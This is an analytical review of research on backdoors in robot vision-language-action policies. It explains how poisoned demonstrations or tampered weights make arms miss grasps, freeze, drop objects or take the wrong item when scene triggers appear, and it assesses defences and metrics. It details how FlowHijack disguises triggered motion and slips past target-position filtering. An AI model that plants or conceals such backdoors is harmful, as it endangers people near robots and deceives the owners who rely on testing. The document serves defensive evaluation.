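# Can target-position filtering and clean fine-tuning remove backdoors from robot policies?

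## Robot policies, backdoors and how their removal is measured

A robot policy is a trained model that turns camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint readings into movements. A backdoor is a hidden response that someone added during training and that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a patch in the camera image, a particular mug on the table, an upside-down cup or a word in the instruction. When triggered, the arm may miss its grasp by a few centimetres, freeze, or carry away a different object. The robot otherwise works normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

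Two of the proposed defences are simple enough for almost any robotics team to apply. Target-position filtering rejects a trajectory if its end point is more than a set distance from the task's target. Clean fine-tuning continues training a released policy on demonstrations that contain no trigger, in the hope that the policy's hidden response to the trigger fades. In *FlowHijack*, An, Luo and colleagues (2026) reported a backdoor that largely survives both defences, and concluded that defences must examine how a policy generates its actions. Whether that conclusion holds depends on how these policies work and on what researchers count as a successful attack.

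### From camera image to movement

Most policies in this literature are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies built on a pretrained model of images and text. A much-studied example is π0, from the company Physical Intelligence. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024, *π0*) built it by adding a smaller "action expert", which produces movements, to an open model of images and text with three billion parameters. At each decision, π0 takes in two or three camera images, a language command and the robot's joint angles. It then predicts a short sequence of future movements all at once, called an action chunk, which the robot carries out before the policy takes in a new image. Black and colleagues used chunks of 50 actions.

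In most of these experiments, a single action for the robot arm is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its rotation, and one to open or close it. Because the position numbers are changes and not fixed coordinates, errors add up within a chunk. In *SilentDrift*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) calculate that an error of one millimetre per step becomes five centimetres over 50 steps, with no new image to correct it.

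VLAs differ in how they produce these numbers. Many of the attack papers use OpenVLA, an open-source model. According to *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), OpenVLA sorts action values into 256 bins, assigns each bin a token, and predicts the tokens one after another, as a language model predicts words. A later variant, OpenVLA-OFT, drops the tokens and outputs a chunk of continuous action values in a single pass.

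π0 uses flow matching, which starts from random noise and moves it step by step until it becomes an action chunk. Training works like this. Take a demonstrated chunk A and a chunk of pure noise ε of the same size, and blend them:

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The number τ runs from 0 to 1. At τ = 0 the blend is all noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated chunk. As τ grows, the blend travels in a straight line from one to the other, and its velocity along that line is the derivative with respect to τ:

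dA^τ/dτ = A − ε

The network receives the blend and the observation, and training pushes its output towards A − ε by penalising the squared difference. (Black and colleagues print this target with the opposite sign, but their blending formula and forward steps require A − ε, which is how An and colleagues write it.) The velocities the network learns across all blends and observations form its vector field.

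When the robot is running there is no demonstration to aim at. The policy draws fresh noise and follows the vector field from τ = 0 to τ = 1. Black and colleagues do this in ten steps, each of which adds a tenth of the predicted velocity v to the current blend:

A^(τ+0.1) = A^τ + 0.1 · v(A^τ, observation)

For example, if one coordinate of the noise is −0.4 and the right action is 0.6, the velocity is 1.0, and ten steps of 0.1 move the coordinate from −0.4 to 0.6. A real network has trained on many demonstrations that fit roughly the same scene. Because predicting the mean minimizes squared error, the network's early velocities point towards an average of plausible actions, then become more specific as the noise decreases.

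An and colleagues conclude from this difference that attacks designed for token models, which swap one token label for another, have no labels to swap in π0, so an attacker has to corrupt the vector field. That describes the mechanism correctly, but an attacker can corrupt the vector field without knowing it exists. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, planted a backdoor in π0 by altering only the demonstrations used in ordinary training. Their attack, GoBA, worked better on π0 than on the token model OpenVLA, with the robot completing the attacker's goal in 97.0% of triggered runs compared with 58.4%.

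Nearly all figures of this kind come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop manipulation. Researchers mostly use four of its suites, each with ten tasks and 50 human demonstrations per task. LIBERO-Spatial varies where the objects are placed, and LIBERO-Object varies which item the arm must put in a basket. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and layout but changes the task. LIBERO-Long, also called LIBERO-10, has longer tasks, such as putting two items in the basket in turn. These are the hardest, and an unpoisoned π0 has a success rate of 85.2% on them, compared with 95.8% to 98.8% on the other suites. Several groups also run trials on a real arm, but these are small, often a few dozen runs.

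### How a backdoor gets in and what it does

One way to plant a backdoor is through the training data. VLAs learn from large pools of demonstrations that come from many contributors and are checked by few people. In the GoBA scenario, the attacker has no access to the model, but publishes a dataset in which a small share of the demonstrations shows a trigger object together with the wrong behaviour, and waits for someone to train on it.

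The other way to plant a backdoor is to tamper with the model itself. Training a VLA is expensive, so developers download a released one and adapt it. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who alters a base model before it is distributed. Their attack, INFUSE, is designed to survive whatever fine-tuning users do afterwards. In An and colleagues' scenario, the attacker tampers with a public model and releases it as a high-performance variant.

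The backdoor's route into the policy affects what the defender can inspect. A team that assembled its own demonstrations can go back and look at them, but a team that downloaded weights can examine only those weights and the robot's behaviour, and it does not know what the trigger is. *TMT* (2026), a paper on a detector that runs alongside the policy, assumes a defender in this second position who has a stock of harmless runs and can read the model's internal values, but has no triggered examples, no description of the trigger and no clean copy of the model for comparison.

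The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists triggers made of words, pixels, physical objects and states. The attacker's goal also varies, and the goal is what counts when judging a defence. *TMT* tests its detector on three attacks that cover the main goals. Suppose the instruction is to pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket.

An attacker may only want the task to fail. In *BadVLA* (2025), a block of pixels, a red mug or a stick in the image makes the arm move in ways unrelated to the task, so that, for example, it never puts the soup in the basket. The pixel block cut OpenVLA's success rate from at least 95% to zero in all four LIBERO suites. The attacker doesn't choose how the task fails. FlowHijack also aims at failure but gives the attacker more control over what the failure looks like.

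GoBA redirects the robot to another goal. The trigger is a box on the table that carries a toxic-material label. The instruction still mentions soup, but the arm picks up the box and sets it down on the right side of the work surface. The policy must approach, grasp, carry and release the box correctly to complete this wrong task.

The narrowest goal of a backdoor is to trigger a single action at a chosen moment. *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) made a policy open its gripper when a red mark appeared in the corner of the image. The mark was timed to appear just after the arm had lifted something, so the arm dropped it. If the gripper is holding a knife, an example given in *TMT*, the same half-second action endangers anyone nearby. Policies without a backdoor also open the gripper many times a day, so this backdoor is hard to detect for any defence that examines actions one at a time.

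### Removed, suppressed or caught

A defence can cut attack success from 100% to 10% in different ways. It may remove the hidden response from the policy's weights. It may leave the response in the weights but add something around the policy that keeps it from appearing. Or the response may still appear, and a monitor detects it and halts the robot. Papers on robot backdoors often report all of these results in the same units, although the results leave the robot's owner in quite different positions.

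*TrustVLA* (2026) is a clear case of suppression. Its method finds the region of the camera image that carries the trigger and paints over it before the policy receives the image. In one sample run, where the task is to put a bowl on the stove, the undefended arm stalls around the patched region, while the defended arm follows the same kind of path as in a clean run. The policy's weights are unchanged, so the backdoor response returns if the owner switches the filter off or an attacker uses a trigger that the filter does not locate.

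Changing a model's weights does not necessarily remove a backdoor. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), a study of image models, argues that a very low attack success rate after repair does not establish that the backdoor's features are gone. It tests repaired models by trying to reactivate the backdoor, and describes an attack that does so using only queries to the model. These results may not hold for robot policies, which are larger and produce movements instead of labels, but the same reasoning applies. A low attack success rate shows that the old trigger no longer works under the test conditions. The backdoor could have been either removed or suppressed, and telling which requires trying to reactivate it. The distinction matters in practice for VLAs because people routinely continue training them after download.

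Detection is measured separately. The detection rate is the share of triggered runs in which the monitor raises an alarm. The false-rejection rate, as *TMT* defines it, is the share of harmless runs with at least one alarm. This definition is demanding because a run contains many decisions, and one false alarm is enough to count the whole run as a false rejection. It is also the relevant definition on a factory floor, where each false alarm stops the work.

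An alarm does not finish the soup task, and it does not by itself make the robot safe, because the arm may be holding something heavy or sharp when it is interrupted. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) sets criteria for a safe stop, using a GoBA-style backdoor in OpenVLA-OFT. A stopping method takes control either when the gripper first touches the trigger box or shortly before the arm would release the box or bring it to the attacker's chosen spot. The evaluation then counts physical incidents: an object that falls more than 10 cm, a box that slips from the gripper, or a bystander object that moves more than 5 cm or tips by more than 45 degrees. The goal is a steady hold, in which the attacker's goal is not met, the arm releases nothing and causes no incident, and the gripper stays within 3 cm of where the takeover happened. Opening the gripper at once would therefore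 fail the test, even though it would defeat the attack.

### What counts as a successful attack

Most papers summarise a backdoor with one number, the attack success rate (ASR), and judge a defence by how far it falls, but they don't all compute it the same way. To compare them, let C be the tested policy's success rate without the trigger (its clean success rate) and T its success rate with it. Let C₀ and T₀ be the same rates for an unpoisoned model.

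An and colleagues use a plain failure count, the share of tasks that fail when the trigger is present, or 1 − T. For SilentDrift, Xu and colleagues measure the loss relative to the policy's own clean success, (C − T)/C. *BadVLA* introduced a normalised formula, which the INFUSE paper adopted:

ASR = min(1, (1 − T/T₀) · C/C₀)

The factor 1 − T/T₀ compares the policy with an unpoisoned model facing the same trigger object. The factor C/C₀ lowers the score if the policy has become worse at clean tasks, because a backdoor that makes the robot fail at them is not stealthy. This factor is capped at 1 because a backdoored policy sometimes does slightly better on clean tasks than the model it is compared with.

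The definitions give somewhat different results when applied to one of the INFUSE experiments. Zhou and colleagues put BadVLA's backdoor into OpenVLA, fine-tuned the policy on clean data, and tested it on LIBERO-Spatial. The fine-tuned policy succeeded in 54.0% of runs with the trigger and 92.4% of runs without it. The unpoisoned model succeeded in 96.2% and 96.9%, respectively. The plain count gives 100 − 54.0, or 46.0%. The relative loss is (92.4 − 54.0)/92.4, or 41.6%. The normalised formula gives (1 − 54.0/96.2) × (92.4/96.9), or 41.8%.

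The choice matters on LIBERO-Goal, though it seemed harmless in the results so far. The same kind of policy had fallen to 75.5% on clean tasks and 67.8% on triggered ones, while the unpoisoned model scored 95.5% in both conditions.

| Definition | Formula | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain failure count | 1 − T | 46.0% | 32.2% |
| Loss relative to clean success | (C − T)/C | 41.6% | 10.2% |
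| Normalised formula | min(1, (1 − T/T₀) · C/C₀) | 41.8% | 22.9% |

The LIBERO-Goal results differ by a factor of three, although they describe one policy and one set of runs, because the policy lost about 20 points of general skill and each formula accounts for that loss differently. The plain count treats every failure as caused by the trigger. The relative loss measures only what changes when the trigger appears, which here is 7.7 points. For judging whether the trigger still has an effect, 10.2% is probably the most useful of these figures, and it is less than half the figure Zhou and colleagues report.

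The measures disagree completely when a policy cannot do any task. When An and colleagues trained a version of FlowHijack without the ordinary task objective, it failed every clean task, and its ASR by the plain count was 100%. *BadVLA* compares its attack with two simpler ones that also left the robot unable to complete any task, with or without the trigger. Both scored 0% by the normalised formula. The relative loss is undefined for such policies because it would require dividing by zero.

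A defence can therefore lower the ASR without weakening the backdoor. If a backdoored policy always fails under the trigger and otherwise performs as well as the unpoisoned model, its normalised score is 100%. A defence that only halves the policy's clean success would lower that score to 50%, even though the policy would still fail every time the trigger appeared. An ASR measured after a defence means little without the clean success rate next to it.

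All three formulas count failures of the original task, but an attacker may also want the robot to do a specific task. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures these separately. Its target success rate is the share of triggered runs in which the robot completes the attacker's task, and its untargeted rate is the share in which the original task fails. The rates need not add up to 100%, because a run in which the arm places the attacker's cup on the plate and ignores the bowl counts towards both. A run in which the arm grabs the cup and drops it counts only towards the untargeted rate.

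A backdoor can make a robot fail its original task far more often than it makes the robot complete the attacker's. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt GoBA on OpenVLA-OFT with very few poisoned demonstrations, the original task failed in 94.2% of triggered runs on LIBERO-Goal, but the robot reached the attacker's goal in only 35.6%. In stage-by-stage counts on LIBERO-Spatial, the arm went to the trigger object almost every time, but the share of runs still on course for the attacker's goal fell by 49.8 percentage points between lifting the object and releasing it. On a real arm, Huang and colleagues' own attack disrupted 72 of 80 instructed tasks and completed the attacker's task in 46.

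The original GoBA experiments show the same thing within a single model. On OpenVLA, the original task failed in 98.9% of triggered runs, the normalised score was 99.6%, and the robot achieved the attacker's goal in 58.4%. Zhou and colleagues also recorded an intermediate result, in which the gripper touched the trigger box but did not complete the attacker's goal. This happened in 33% to 41% of OpenVLA runs, depending on the suite. In those runs, the robot was following the attacker's plan but was too clumsy to complete it. A defence that made a policy slightly clumsier would move more runs into this intermediate group, lowering target success without changing the hidden response to the trigger.

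Long tasks add to the difficulty. Li and colleagues' benchmark measures failure, frozen arms and targeted attacks separately. In its tests without any defense, one targeted backdoor in OpenVLA reached its goal in every run on LIBERO-Object but in only 19.2% of runs on LIBERO-10, which has longer tasks.

DropVLA (Xu et al.) uses a different measure, counting an attack as successful if the gripper opens within 0.05 seconds of the trigger's appearance. This suits an attacker who cares about timing, but it is a poor way to evaluate defences, because a defence that delayed the opening by a tenth of a second would bring the measured success rate to zero while the object still fell.

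### Why the failure count never reaches zero

Robots also fail for reasons unrelated to backdoors. When Huang and colleagues tested unpoisoned models with their trigger object present, OpenVLA failed the original task in 32.3% of runs, π0 in 8.7%, π0.5 (its successor) in 5.9% and OpenVLA-OFT in 5.8%. On the long tasks, OpenVLA failed in 56.0% of runs.

Part of this is ordinary task failure, and part seems to be distraction. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of attacks that alter the scene but not the model, reports that π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs action tokens, failed 14.5% of LIBERO runs without a patch and 20.8% with a harmless patch in view. An unfamiliar object can therefore lower a policy's success rate by several percentage points even if it isn't a backdoor trigger.

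A perfect defence on OpenVLA would therefore leave the plain failure count at about 32%, which a reader might take to mean that a third of the backdoor had survived. Measuring the loss relative to clean success reduces this error but does not remove it. Huang and colleagues list a clean success rate of 76.5% for the unpoisoned OpenVLA, taken from published evaluations that may have used a somewhat different protocol. The same model succeeds 67.7% of the time with the trigger object present, so the relative measure gives it an "attack success" of 11.5% even though it has no backdoor. The normalised formula has the advantage of giving zero in that case by construction, but it requires running the unpoisoned model with the trigger in the scene.

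An and colleagues' main results include no such run for the clean π0. The highest ASR they report for FlowHijack on LIBERO-10 with an object's state as the trigger is 64.4%, so 35.6% of triggered runs succeeded. The same policy succeeded in 82.8% of clean runs, so the loss relative to clean success is 57.0%, which is still a potent backdoor. The ASR is about seven points higher because it also counts failures that the policy would mostly have produced without the trigger.

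## How the FlowHijack backdoor changes a robot's motion

An and colleagues tested target-position filtering and clean fine-tuning only against their own attack, FlowHijack, so what a robot's owner can learn from those tests depends on how FlowHijack changes the arm's motion.

The FlowHijack attacker has full access to the weights of the open π0 model and fine-tunes it on ordinary demonstrations mixed with some poisoned ones, using a modified training objective, before releasing it. The attacker wants the failure to be reliable and the movement to look normal enough that someone who sees the arm miss a bowl takes it for an ordinary error.

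### Triggers that belong in the scene

FlowHijack's triggers are things that could be in a real workspace anyway, so they are harder to notice than a block of white pixels or a bright red mug. Some are the state of an object unrelated to the task, such as an inverted cup, an open drawer or a cup with its lid on. Others are in the background, such as a potted plant, a white bag, or a person wearing a watch or a plaid shirt.

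The backdoor depends on the cup's orientation. On LIBERO-Goal, the backdoored policy failed only about 10% of tasks when the cup was upright or on its side, but nearly every task when it was inverted. These policies fail 2% to 6% of LIBERO-Goal tasks with no trigger present, so the few extra failures could come from the cup distracting the policy or weakly triggering the backdoor. A buyer could therefore run hundreds of trials with upright cups without discovering the backdoor. The attack success rate stayed at 95% or above when An and colleagues moved the inverted cup, or halved or doubled its size.

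An and colleagues decided against putting triggers in the instruction after two small tests on an unpoisoned π0. Adding "with cup" to an instruction to open a drawer changed nothing, and the arm still put the bowl on the plate when they deleted "bowl" from the instruction. They conclude that the policy relies mostly on vision. But nobody had trained this model to respond to a trigger word, so the tests are weak evidence about whether one would work.

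### Pose-locking and initial perturbation

For scenes with the trigger, FlowHijack trains the network towards a malicious action chunk A* instead of the demonstrated chunk A. It does this only in the early part of generation, from τ = 0 to τ = 0.4, which π0 covers in the first four of its ten steps. An and colleagues try two choices of A*.

In pose-locking, A* is the same constant chunk for every task, such as a zero pose or a home position, so the arm freezes or moves toward a fixed posture. Because neither behavior depends on where the bowl or the drawer is, the arm usually ends up far from its target.

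In initial perturbation, A* is the correct chunk plus a small constant offset:

A* = A + δ

When the trigger is present, the arm still approaches the right object in roughly the right way, but arrives slightly to one side. In one trial on a real arm, the task was to put an ink bottle on a sheet of paper, and the trigger was a white bag in the background. The gripper drifted, hovered at a distance from the bottle and missed it. In another trial, the task was to put a blue bowl on a plate, and the trigger was a covered cup. The gripper stopped short of the bowl's rim and closed without grasping the bowl.

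An and colleagues' filter, which measures the distance between the end point and the target, stops most pose-locked runs but lets most perturbed runs through.

### Matching the size of the velocities

A malicious chunk can give itself away by making the arm move too fast or too jerkily. FlowHijack therefore adds a penalty to training, which An and colleagues call a dynamics mimicry regularizer:

L_mimic = average of | ‖v(A^τ, o⁺)‖ − ‖v(A^τ, o)‖ |

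Here o is an ordinary observation, o⁺ is the observation with the trigger, v is the velocity the network predicts, and the double bars denote its size. The penalty pushes the size of the triggered velocity towards that of the normal one but does not constrain its direction. For example, a normal velocity of (0.3, 0.4) has a size of 0.5. A malicious velocity of (0.5, 0) has the same size, so it incurs no penalty, even though it points 53 degrees away.

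These velocities describe the process that turns noise into actions, not the speed of the arm. Starting from a noise value of 0.4, an action of 0.6 needs a velocity of 0.2, and an action of 0.2 needs a velocity of −0.2. The two velocities have the same size, but the first action moves the arm three times as far. Averaged over many draws of noise, the penalty favours malicious chunks that are about as large as normal ones, but it doesn't directly control how the movement is spread within a chunk. As evidence that the penalty works anyway, An and colleagues show the arm's speed during one task and a plot in which the malicious and normal vector fields overlap.

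Leaving out the penalty that creates the disguise had little effect on the attack success rate (ASR). In tests by An and colleagues, it changed the ASR by at most 2.3 percentage points on any LIBERO suite.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

The table gives clean success first and ASR (the plain failure count) second, both in percent, for the two kinds of scene-based trigger.

| Trigger | Attack | LIBERO-10 | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Spatial |
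|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unpoisoned π0 | 85.2 / – | 95.8 / – | 98.8 / – | 96.8 / – |
| Object state | Adapted BadVLA | 74.7 / 62.2 | 94.4 / 11.2 | 96.7 / 68.9 | 95.1 / 13.4 |
| Object state | Pose-locking | 82.2 / 57.8 | 94.0 / 100 | 98.0 / 71.1 | 95.8 / 73.3 |
| Object state | Initial perturbation | 82.8 / 64.4 | 97.8 / 100 | 98.8 / 73.1 | 96.0 / 91.1 |
| Background | Adapted BadVLA | 69.6 / 67.1 | 94.5 / 11.7 | 97.1 / 71.1 | 95.3 / 15.3 |
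| Background | Pose-locking | 79.1 / 88.9 | 94.4 / 97.8 | 97.3 / 68.9 | 96.0 / 100 |
| Background | Initial perturbation | 81.8 / 88.9 | 94.9 / 100 | 96.4 / 66.7 | 96.7 / 100 |

FlowHijack has little effect on the robot's performance when no trigger is present. It lowers the success rate by 6.1 percentage points on the long tasks of LIBERO-10 and by at most 2.4 points elsewhere. When a trigger is present, the attack almost always works on LIBERO-Goal, with either kind of trigger. It is less reliable on LIBERO-Object, where the robot still completes the task in about 30% of triggered runs, and on LIBERO-10, where it does so in 36% to 42% of runs with an object-state trigger.

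The comparison with *BadVLA* needs care because the original attack was built for OpenVLA, and An and colleagues adapted it to π0. *BadVLA* first trains the perception part of the model to give triggered and clean images different internal features, then freezes that part and trains the action part on clean data. The adapted version reaches an ASR of 95% to 100% with a block of white pixels, but only 11% to 16% with scene-based triggers on LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Spatial. In their explanation, a well-trained vision model gives an inverted cup and an upright one nearly the same features, so an attack that tries to separate them works against what the model has learned.

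That may well be right for those two suites, but it doesn't explain the others. On LIBERO-Object, the adapted BadVLA reaches about 70%, level with FlowHijack, and does slightly better with background triggers. On LIBERO-10, it scores between FlowHijack's two variants when the trigger is an object's state, but that score includes many ordinary failures, because it also fails a quarter of the clean tasks.

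Some of these figures probably rest on few runs. Of the eleven FlowHijack ASRs in the table that are below 100%, ten match a whole number of failures out of 45, after rounding (64.4% is 29 of 45, for example, and 91.1% is 41). If there were 45 runs, the 95% confidence interval around 64.4% is about 50% to 77%, and most of the differences between pose-locking and initial perturbation could be chance. An and colleagues also report two different ASRs for initial perturbation with an object-state trigger on LIBERO-Spatial, 91.1% in their main results and 100% in a later comparison, with the same clean success rate in both.

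That later comparison also includes a policy trained without the term that plants the backdoor. Its ASR is 0.0% on all four suites, which would mean it completed every LIBERO-10 task with the trigger in view, even though it failed 15.6% of them without the trigger. The zeros must come from a different measure or an easier set of runs, but they still suggest that the trigger objects alone do not stop the robot from working.

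The trials on a real arm covered ten tasks, five at a desk and five in a kitchen. An and colleagues write that the backdoored policies kept performing well on normal tasks and consistently failed when the trigger was present, but they give no success rates for either condition. The trials therefore show that the backdoor can work outside a simulator, but not how often.

### Does the solver amplify an early error?

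An and colleagues attribute FlowHijack's strength to "early injection, full-path amplification". Training corrupts the vector field only up to τ = 0.4. The solver, which adds up the velocities step by step, is then supposed to enlarge the small early error over the rest of the path. They also say the field stays largely unchanged after τ = 0.4, which would make the backdoor hard to find by inspecting the field.

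A one-dimensional calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why the explanation is incomplete. If the benign action is 0.10, the malicious action is 0.15 and the starting noise is 0, a clean policy moves at a velocity of 0.10 and reaches 0.04 at τ = 0.4. The backdoored policy moves at 0.15 and reaches 0.06, which is 0.02 too far. What happens after that depends entirely on the velocity field at later values of τ.

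One candidate is a field that points from wherever the action currently is to the benign target. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022), the original paper on the method, derives a field of this kind for a single target. *StocBench* (2026), a benchmark for generative models, writes it out, and when the leftover noise is negligible it reduces to

v = (target − current value) / (1 − τ)

At τ = 0.4 this gives (0.10 − 0.06)/0.6, or about 0.067. The policy slows down and reaches exactly 0.10 after the remaining six steps. The other candidate is a field that keeps the benign velocity of 0.10 wherever the action is.

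| Field after τ = 0.4 | Later velocity | Final action | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points at the benign target | 0.067 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Constant benign velocity | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Still malicious | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The error disappears in the first case, stays the same in the second, and grows only in the third, where the later field is also corrupted.

In general, an error grows along the path only where the velocity increases with the current value, so an action that is already too far along is pushed further. This can happen when demonstrations show two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Near the dividing line, a slight push can decide which way the arm goes. A real policy is probably closer to the first row of the table in most cases, because the network learns an average of plausible velocities, and its field therefore points at a single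 action whenever the scene leaves only one sensible choice. *When One Step Is Enough* (Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found few genuine alternatives in robot datasets. Black and colleagues likewise expect a robot's observation to narrow down the right action far more than a text label narrows down an image.

A choice between two options also would not explain initial perturbation well, because nobody demonstrated a grasp that misses by a small margin. An and colleagues say that the early field sets the overall plan and the later field settles the details. A small offset is a detail, so by their account the later field should be able to correct it.

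Two papers on a different kind of attack, in which policies without a backdoor are fed altered camera images, are also relevant. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) put an adversarial patch in π0's view during a single early step only. The resulting change in velocity first shrank and then grew again about threefold, which they take as support for amplification. However, they tracked the velocity and not the final action. In the first row of the table, the later velocity stays a third below normal to the end, but the final action is still exactly correct because the change in velocity corrects for the early disturbance. So their result shows that an early disturbance has lasting effects inside π0, but not that the resulting action is further off.

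*Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) appeals to a mathematical bound on how far an error can grow from step to step. Such a bound sets only a maximum, so it also holds for a velocity field that removes the error altogether.

FlowHijack does make tasks fail, so something must keep the later field from undoing the early push. The most likely explanation is that the trigger still affects the velocities after τ = 0.4. The same network supplies the velocities at every step, and the trigger stays in the image throughout, so a network trained to respond to the cup at τ = 0.4 would probably also respond to it at 0.5. Nothing in the training teaches the network to return to the benign direction after τ = 0.4 when the trigger is present. FlowHijack's ordinary training term uses clean scenes, and its mimicry penalty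 covers the whole path but restricts only the size of the triggered velocities.

Small errors could also build up over successive chunks. Xu and colleagues calculated a five-centimetre drift for SilentDrift by assuming that the robot carries out all 50 actions of a chunk. Black and colleagues' robots replan after 16 or 25 actions, and Pan and colleagues' LIBERO setup after five, so an offset of one millimetre per action would add 16, 25 or 5 millimetres before the next image. A new image lets the policy correct some of this, but if the trigger is still in view, the next chunk carries the same offset. If each chunk adds 5 millimetres and the policy removes half of the visible error each time, the error settles at 10 millimetres, which could be enough to spoil a tight grasp.

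An and colleagues' test of the training window fits this reading better than it fits amplification. On LIBERO-Goal with initial perturbation, the ASR was 23.9% when the corrupted window ended at τ = 0.1, 57.4% when it ended at 0.2, and 100% when it ended at 0.4 or later. If the solver enlarged early errors, an error introduced in the first tenth of the path would have the most room to grow, but that version had the lowest ASR. An and colleagues think a very short window gives the network too little training signal to learn the malicious field, and Tae and Lee agree. That is plausible and may be the whole reason. But a longer window would also push the action further off course and leave less of the path for a correction, so the test doesn't distinguish between these causes. An experiment that could do so would show the trigger to a finished FlowHijack policy for only the first four steps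 and then measure the final chunk.

Sujit and colleagues found that π0.5 does about as well on LIBERO with one generation step as with ten (98.9% against 98.5% on the three suites of shorter tasks, and 94.4% for both on LIBERO-10). Owners therefore have a good reason to switch to the faster setting. But a single step uses only the velocity at τ = 0, where FlowHijack has corrupted the field. In the one-dimensional example, the policy would go straight to 0.15, with no later steps to correct it.

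Pan and colleagues suggest, but do not test, a monitor that compares the actions a policy produces with different numbers of steps. If FlowHijack's influence ended at τ = 0.4 and the field after that pointed at the benign target, one step would give 0.15 and ten steps would give 0.10, so the monitor could detect the difference. If the influence lasts to the end of the path, both settings give 0.15 and there is no difference to detect.

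## Filtering by where the arm ends up

Pose-locking and BadVLA both tend to leave the arm far from where the task should have taken it. An and colleagues used that observation to build a defence called target-position filtering, which looks only at where the arm stopped.

### What the filter measures

The filter needs two positions: p, the arm's end point when the trajectory is over, and g, the location of the task's target. It computes the Euclidean distance between them, which is the ordinary straight-line distance:

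d = √((pₓ − gₓ)² + (p_y − g_y)² + (p_z − g_z)²)

The filter rejects the run if d is larger than the defender's threshold. Suppose the task is to put a bowl on a plate. If the gripper stops 3 cm to the right of the plate's centre and 4 cm in front of it, d is 5 cm, so the filter accepts the run with a 10 cm threshold and rejects it with a 4 cm one.

The robot's joint readings give the gripper's position, p. The target's position, g, is harder to get. In LIBERO, a defence can read the exact coordinates of every object from the simulator. On a real robot, someone has to supply them. One careful measurement is enough in a factory cell with fixed bins, but on a kitchen counter a vision system has to work out which plate the instruction means and estimate where it is, with some error.

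The estimate also has to be independent of the policy. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a collision filter for VLAs that reads the intended target from the policy's attention (the weights that show which parts of the image the model uses) and updates it at every step. Locating the target this way takes little extra work if the policy has no backdoor. But Huang and colleagues designed their attack to draw attention towards the trigger object and away from the instructed one. An end-point filter that took its target from such a policy could measure the distance to the attacker's object and accept the run.

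Another difficulty is that the filter can prevent harm only if the defender knows where the arm will end up before it gets there, and π0 does not plan a whole trajectory in advance. In the LIBERO protocol that Huang and colleagues follow, it carries out five actions, takes in new images and predicts again, for up to 300 steps, or 60 predictions, on LIBERO-Goal. A defender can add up the position changes in one chunk of actions to find where that chunk will end, but most chunks in a normal, successful run end in mid-air, far from the target. The alternative is to run the policy first in a simulated copy of the scene that includes the trigger, but few owners could build one.

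An and colleagues do not say when their filter acts. They score runs by whether the task failed, so they presumably let each run finish before filtering. Used that way, the filter can stop the robot from starting another run, but it cannot undo what the arm has already done.

### The test on FlowHijack

An and colleagues tried three thresholds. Their unfiltered figures match the LIBERO-Goal results for object-state triggers, so they probably used those policies.

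| Measure | No filter | 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, pose-locking | 100% | 82.2% | 51.1% | 17.8% |
| ASR, initial perturbation | 100% | 91.1% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| Clean success, pose-locking | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| Clean success, initial perturbation | 97.8% | 97.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% |

The ASR here needs some interpretation. It is the plain failure count, and a run that the filter rejects has not completed its task either. If An and colleagues had counted rejected runs as failures, the ASR could not have fallen. If they had dropped rejected runs from the count altogether, it would have stayed at 100%, because all the remaining runs failed too. The filtered figures are therefore most likely the share of all triggered runs that failed and also got past the filter. (The robot might instead have tried again after a rejection, but they mention no retries.)

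On this reading, the 10 cm filter detected 82.2% of pose-locked runs and 17.8% of perturbed ones. The robot completed no more tasks than before. The filter also leaves the backdoor in the weights.

Clean success changed by less than one percentage point, which suggests that the filter rejected very few successful harmless runs. This change doesn't measure the false-rejection rate, because a harmless run that fails anyway and ends in the wrong place would trigger the filter without affecting clean success.

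The percentages here, like those in the main FlowHijack results, probably come from 45 runs each. The six filtered ASRs correspond to 37, 23 and 8 successful attacks for pose-locking, and 41, 39 and 37 for initial perturbation. Only about one in 22 percentages with one decimal place matches a whole number of runs out of 45, so all six are unlikely to match by chance.

Wilson's formula, a standard way to put an interval around a proportion, then shows how precise the results are. With an observed share q, n runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

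(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives an interval of 69% to 91% for 37 of 45 runs and 9% to 31% for 8 of 45. The intervals are far apart, so the difference between the two attacks at 10 cm is almost certainly real. The same holds at 0.5 m, where the intervals are 37% to 65% for pose-locking and 74% to 94% for initial perturbation. At 1.0 m the attacks differ by four runs, which could be chance.

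It is less certain that tightening the threshold did anything against initial perturbation, where only four fewer attacks succeeded at 0.1 m than at 1.0 m. An and colleagues probably used separate runs for each threshold, because the clean success rate rises from 96.9% at 0.5 m to 97.1% at 0.1 m, and tightening the threshold on the same runs could not have added successes. The difference of four could therefore again be chance, rather than attacks that ended between the two distances. The intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because 45 runs on a suite of ten tasks must repeat some tasks, and runs of the same task tend to fail in the same way.

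### Why a near miss gets through

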